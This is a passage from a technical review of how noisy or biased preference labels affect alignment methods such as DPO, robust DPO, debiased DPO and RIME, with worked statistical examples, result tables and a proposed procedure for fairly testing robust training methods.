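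The correction requires $q$ to be above zero for every text the policy can write. If the experiment draws from a fixed collection, every newly composed text has $q(t)=0$. The randomized ratings then correct $m$ only on texts in the collection, and the estimate of the policy's value on other texts depends on $m$ alone. Lin and colleagues expect this to matter little once the language model has learned to write in the style of the collection. DRPO has a milder form of the same problem, because the policy that produced its comparisons could also have produced other responses. DRPO also reduces variance by using each comparison in both directions, which cannot be done with single ratings.

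### Which annotator saw which comparison

Random assignment matters for comparisons too. DRPO's weights correct for how often each response appears in the data but not for who judged it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes what can go wrong when a trait such as expertise affects both the comparisons people see and the choices they make. It found no earlier alignment work that dealt with this problem.

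Suppose half the users are experts, who choose A over B 90% of the time, and half are novices, who choose A 50% of the time. Across all users, A wins 70% of the time. But if experts supply 80% of the labels on this comparison, A wins 82% of them, and DRPO's score for always giving A converges to 0.66 instead of 0.60. A trainer who knows who the experts are can weight their labels by $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and the novices' by $0.5/0.2=2.5$, which restores the 70%. A doubly robust version would also model how each group chooses, and would give the right answer if either the assignment rates or the predicted choices were correct.

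Doubly robust correction works only if the dataset records every trait that affects both which comparisons annotators see and which responses they choose, and if each group has some chance of seeing each comparison. Even PRISM's detailed profiles probably miss some traits that shaped the prompts its participants wrote. Assigning comparisons to annotators at random avoids the problem without any model.

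### Correcting cheap AI labels with a few human ones

A small set of trusted labels supplies the protection against wrong labels that DRPO lacks. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, assume that a trainer has many labels $\hat Z$ from an AI judge, and both $\hat Z$ and a human label $Z$ on a smaller set. Their debiased DPO minimizes

$$\underset{\text{AI-labelled set}}{\text{average}}\;\ell(\hat Z)\;-\;\underset{\text{human-labelled set}}{\text{average}}\;v\,\big[\ell(\hat Z)-\ell(Z)\big],$$

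where $\ell$ is the DPO loss and the weight $v$ adjusts for any difference in how the two sets of responses came about. Suppose the AI judge chooses A over B 85% of the time and people choose it 70% of the time. Training on the AI labels alone gives a reward gap of $\log(0.85/0.15)=1.7$. The human-labelled set reveals that the judge favours A by 15 percentage points too much, and the corrected loss has its minimum at a gap of 0.85, which matches the 70%.

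Their second method, debiased identity preference optimization, uses the AI judge as $\hat g$ in essentially the same formula as DRPO and computes the residuals from the human labels. It needs no reward model. Its error again contains a product of two errors, the judge's and that of the policy assumed to have produced the human-labelled responses. Xia and colleagues prove that the method eventually beats training on the human labels alone, but the proof assumes that the judge's error shrinks to zero.

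How much human labelling this saves depends on how often the judge and people disagree. For debiased DPO, the part of the error bound that comes from $n$ human labels is of order $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the disagreement rate, so a small $\nu$ would mean that fewer human labels are needed. But on a pair where people split 70 to 30, even a judge that always picks the majority's choice disagrees with 30% of the human labels, because an AI judge can predict how pairs differ but not which annotators will dissent.

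The experiments simulated an AI judge by flipping 40% of the correct labels at random and then restoring the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. On film reviews, with GPT-4o-mini standing in for human annotators, the results were:

| Training | Average positivity | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.47 | – |
| DPO on all available labels | 0.89 | 83.9% |
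| Debiased DPO | 0.97 | 93.3% |
| DPO with every label correct | 0.99 | 96.1% |

Debiased DPO recovered most of the loss, but the comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of running DPO on only the correctly labelled fifth of the data, which might have done as well or better. When people choose A 70% of the time, a correct label has a variance of 0.21, whereas the difference between that label and a copy of it flipped 40% of the time has a variance of 0.37. The correction therefore adds more noise than the flipped labels remove. Random flips also differ from the errors of an AI judge, which tend to follow length, position or style.

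*DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports that models trained mostly on synthetic labels matched or exceeded those trained entirely on human ones. *ABC-Align* (2026) tested its version on school-level mathematics problems, using a 3-billion-parameter model and answers that a program could check. It outperformed the other methods at every share of verified answers, and its lead was largest when that share was smallest.

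*ABC-Align* also cites a 2025 proof that this reduction in labeling has a limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many AI labels the trainer adds. This limit applies to developers who want to train a model beyond the level of their best available judge.

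## Testing whether a method holds up

The first tests of a robust method usually come from its inventors, who choose the noise, the settings and the judge. Each choice can favour their method, even unintentionally. In the main test of robust DPO, for example, every pair had the same chance of a flipped label, as the method's loss assumes. A more informative test includes errors the method was not designed for and gives the standard, non-robust method an equal chance to do well.

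### When the test labels are wrong too

Developers often score a reward model by how often it picks the response that annotators preferred, in comparisons kept out of training. Annotators make mistakes on those comparisons as well. Suppose random flips affect a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels, and a model picks the better response with probability $a$. As with the policy scores in the previous section, its measured accuracy is then

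$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a model that is truly 90% accurate scores 74%, and one that is 85% accurate scores 71%. The better model still scores higher, but the difference shrinks from 5 points to 3. The last column of the table shows how many test comparisons it takes for the difference to reach two standard errors, assuming that both models judge the same comparisons and that exactly one model is right on 9% of them.

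| Test labels flipped | Better model scores | Worse model scores | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 85% | 140 |
| 10% | 82% | 78% | 220 |
| 20% | 74% | 71% | 400 |
| 40% | 58% | 57% | 3,600 |

If each model had its own test set, flipping 20% of the labels would raise the number of comparisons needed to about 1,800 per model. A tester who knows the flip rate can convert a measured accuracy of 74% back to 90%, but this doesn't reduce the data needed, because the conversion widens the margin of error by the same factor as the difference between models.

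A bias shared by the annotators can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 20% of the test labels are wrong, all because annotators chose a long answer over a better short one. A perfect model scores 80%, while a model that copies the annotators' bias scores 100%. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) reports a reversal in image classification, where one classifier led another by 46.5% to 45.9% on noisy labels but trailed it by 65.8% to 69.9% on clean labels.

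### Errors that a filter cannot see

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME, the robot-control method that drops or reverses labels that are very unlikely under its reward model. They compared it with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which don't filter labels, on three walking and running tasks and three manipulation tasks. A program with access to the true reward labelled pairs of clips and got 10% to 40% of them wrong. In some tests the errors were random, and in others they fell on the most similar clips, the clips whose joint torques differed most, the pairs that the reward model currently scored as nearly equal, or a mixture of these.

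The table shows the average final score on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated robot learns to run.

| Pairs the program mislabels | RIME, 10% wrong | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | RIME, 40% wrong | PEBBLE, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 635 | 309 | 234 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 435 | 270 | 231 |
| Clips with very different torques | 642 | 600 | 114 | 135 |
| Near-ties for the reward model | 550 | 673 | 2 | 188 |
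| Similar clips that are also near-ties | 562 | 672 | 0 | 280 |

RIME did better than PEBBLE when the errors were random, but with 40% errors on near-ties, RIME learned almost nothing. A filter can't separate wrong labels from correct ones on close pairs. The mistakes it lets through can still be serious, because two clips that an unfinished reward model scores alike may have very different true rewards. Once the reward model has learned from these mistakes, the filter may also start to reject correct labels that contradict the model.

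The abstract states that methods without a filter can outperform a noise-robust one (RIME) in the majority of settings. This is true only if RIME is compared with whichever of the three plain methods did best in each setting. On the three walking and running tasks, at least one plain method had a higher final average than RIME in 51 of 96 settings. If all four methods were equally good, that would happen in about 72. (Li and colleagues report that RIME was not the best in 94%, 63% and 56% of cases on these tasks, but their tables of final scores give 81%, 50% and 28%.) Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher average in 62 of the 96 settings, and in 51 of 60 on the manipulation tasks. RIME lost to PEBBLE more often than it won on only one of the six tasks, HalfCheetah.

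Each score is an average over five runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 150, which is typical of the walking and running tasks, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 95. A 100-point lead is then weak evidence that one method is better, and it would reach two standard errors only with about 18 runs per method. RIME's two collapses at 40% are differences of about three standard errors. That would be fairly strong evidence from a single planned comparison, but it is weaker here because the two were picked out of 96.

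The design also makes some comparisons less fair than they look. Near-ties depend on each method's own reward model, so RIME and PEBBLE received different wrong labels. For the mixture of torque differences and near-ties, Li and colleagues tried several proportions and kept an "optimum" for each task and noise level. If they kept the mixture that hurt RIME most, the test is biased against RIME. Their published formula for torque noise would flip half of all labels on average when the clips appear in random order, so the runs with 10% to 40% noise must have used a different rule.

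The study does show that the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much wrong labels harm training. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, supplied the labels and got 46% of them wrong. The system trained on them scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random (scores closer to zero are better). Most of Qwen's mistakes were on images in which the pole leaned at similar angles, so they did little harm to the reward model. In a harder task, moving a football into a goal, neither this model nor two larger ones gave labels good enough to learn from.

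Knowing which pairs of clips are likely to be mislabelled can be more useful than a general filter. When the program mislabelled similar clips on a walking task, training only on the less similar half of the pairs beat RIME at noise levels of 30% and 40%. This approach requires knowing the kind of error in advance, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is a strict assumption.

### Few outside tests on language models

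Most comparisons of robust losses on language models come from teams with a competing method. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) tested how losses designed for randomly flipped labels perform when the labels have a consistent bias. They trained Llama-2-7B on data in which some labels favoured the longer response or the more harmful one. Their method, CNRPO, first learns the bias from a separate set of examples. Win rates were based on GPT-4's judgments, and a reward model trained on clean data scored harmfulness, where lower is better.

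| Method | Win rate, 30% length-biased labels | Average length in tokens | Harmfulness, 15% harmful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 3.67 |
| IPO | 45.2% | 372 | 3.57 |
| Robust DPO | 57.0% | 450 | 3.96 |
| Label smoothing | 33.5% | 366 | 3.28 |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 | 2.94 |

Robust DPO won most often after training on length-biased labels, but it also produced the longest answers. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so GPT-4 may have rewarded the bias the method was meant to resist. With harmful labels, robust DPO came last. Its correction assumes that labels are flipped at random, but these flips all favoured harmful responses. The win rates come from 150 prompts and have margins of error of about 8 points. CNRPO's low harmfulness is partly due to its extra examples of the bias. A fair test would have let the other methods use those examples too.

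*PLC-DPO* (2026) tests its method for estimating how likely each label is to be flipped. The test flipped labels on hard pairs and measured how often the method rated a flipped label as more suspect than an unflipped one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The method did so 29% of the time when 5% of labels were flipped, 37% at 10%, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. At the 5% rate, it gave the flipped labels an average flip probability of 7% and the others 28%, so it rated the planted errors as less likely to be wrong than the remaining labels. This is consistent with RIME's trouble with near-ties.

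Random errors can do more harm than errors that follow a pattern. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on graded preferences stayed stable when labels were shifted systematically but got worse with random errors. Its safety scores held up better than its scores on reasoning and difficult chat questions, so an average over topics would have hidden part of the damage. *PORT* (2026), which proposes another robust loss, also tested label flips that depend on the reward gap. A method tested on only one kind of noise could do much better or much worse on another.

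Tests with real, identified annotators are even rarer. One is the test of RE-PO on MultiPref, but RE-PO's inventors ran it and included no other robust method. There seem to be few, if any, independent comparisons of several robust methods on such data.

### The plain baseline needs tuning too

A robust loss can outperform a plain loss only because the plain loss is poorly tuned. Suppose the true reward gap is 1 and $\tau=0.1$. Trained on clean labels, DPO would raise the log-odds of the better response by 10. With 20% of labels flipped, the fitted gap shrinks to 0.57 and the log-odds rise by only 5.7. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.057 brings the increase back to 10. As with annotators who guess, this correction is incomplete. For a true gap of 3, the increase would be 21 instead of 30. But tuning $\tau$ would still remove part of the advantage that a robust loss has over DPO at a fixed $\tau$.

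*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) compares its losses with DPO, label smoothing, robust DPO and ROPO on HH and UltraFeedback, with up to 40% of labels flipped. It sets $\tau$ at 0.1 for every method, so the results don't show how much of any gain the other methods could have matched with better settings. The same problem occurs in research on image classification, where *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) criticises the common practice of using one learning rate for losses whose gradients differ in size, because it leaves unclear whether the other methods would have done better with a proper search.

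Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, show how much tuning can matter. For each of eight losses for training on comparisons, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, they tried at least six values of a scale parameter like $\tau$ and four learning rates. On summaries of Reddit posts, the tuned methods won between 87% and 93% of comparisons with reference summaries. The lowest-scoring method, ASFT, had gained 43 points from tuning the scale parameter alone, far more than the roughly six points between the best and worst tuned methods.

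On a harder benchmark, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the tuned methods scored between 13.5% and 21.5%. SimPO scored highest and DPO scored 19.0%, but their margins of error overlapped. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many reported advantages over DPO disappear after tuning. They seem to have chosen the settings on the same benchmarks they report, which inflates every method's scores. Their results give reason to doubt small gains from noise-robust losses, but they did not test any of those losses or add wrong labels to the data.

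A method that improves when researchers add noise may be poorly tuned. DPO-PRO improved this way in its public-health test, and *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) suggests that the noise kept the model from fitting a fixed dataset too closely. If so, stopping training earlier or raising $\tau$ might produce the same benefit, and a fair baseline would include both.

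### Tuning without clean labels

Robust methods have settings to choose, such as the flip rate in robust DPO or the cap in R3M. Researchers who add the noise themselves can use the clean labels to choose these settings, but a user with only noisy data can't. In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), most methods for noisy image labels did better when tuned on clean labels, so results obtained that way overstate what a user would get.

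Held-out noisy labels are often good enough for tuning. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that they can be used to identify the better model when errors depend only on the true class and the correct label remains the most likely one. For comparisons with the responses in random order, these conditions amount to a uniform flip rate below one half. The formula for measured accuracy above shows why the better model still scores higher in that case.

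In *crowd-hpo*, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on real human labelling errors. They used five classification datasets, mostly labelled by crowd workers, and made seven versions of each with different numbers of labels and amounts of error. For each of 13 methods, most of which estimate annotators' reliability, they tried 50 combinations of settings and chose among them in several ways. One was to score each combination against the majority vote of the held-out labels. Another was to rank the combinations by several noisy measures and pick the one with the best average rank.

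Default settings did poorly across all 13 methods. Choosing settings by average rank came fairly close to choosing them with the true labels, and even the simple majority vote helped substantially. Tuning also changed which method looked best. On a set of news articles, one method fell from first with default settings to fifth after tuning with true labels, while another rose from ninth to first. Herde and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies and found none that had tuned systematically on noisy labels.

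These tasks have correct answers, so the results apply better to errors in preference labels than to real disagreement. If most annotators share a bias, tuning on their labels will select the settings that best reproduce that bias.

### A test procedure

Someone who wants to know whether a robust method is worth using could proceed as follows.

1. Train on several kinds of noise. Use random flips, flips on close pairs, a shared bias such as a preference for length, and a small attack on one topic, and include a run with no added errors to see what the method costs on ordinary data. Give every method the same wrong labels where possible. Repeat each run with different random seeds, and use the spread to decide how many more runs the comparison needs.

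2. Tune a plain baseline. Allow it as many trials as the robust method, covering at least the learning rate, $\tau$ and the length of training. If the robust method uses trusted labels or examples of a bias, let the baseline use them as well.

3. Choose all settings on held-out labels that contain the same errors as the training data, and keep the clean labels for the final score. If real users would have 200 trusted labels, every method may tune on 200 trusted labels, but not on 10,000.

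4. Report results by annotator group and by topic, since an average can hide a loss for a minority, as it did in the MaxMin-RLHF experiment. If a small group supplies only 200 of 1,000 test comparisons, its accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the tester should collect extra labels from that group.

5. Ask people to compare the trained models' answers. They should be people who did not label the training data, and they should see the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. Allow ties, and repeat some questions to measure how consistent each person is. If people prefer the robust model's answers 55% of the time, about 400 judgements put that result two standard errors above an even split. If a fifth of the judgements are random flips, the 55% will look like 53% and the tester will need about 1,100. An AI judge can add cheap judgements, but only after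 the tester has compared its verdicts with the human ones, including on pairs where the better answer is the shorter one.
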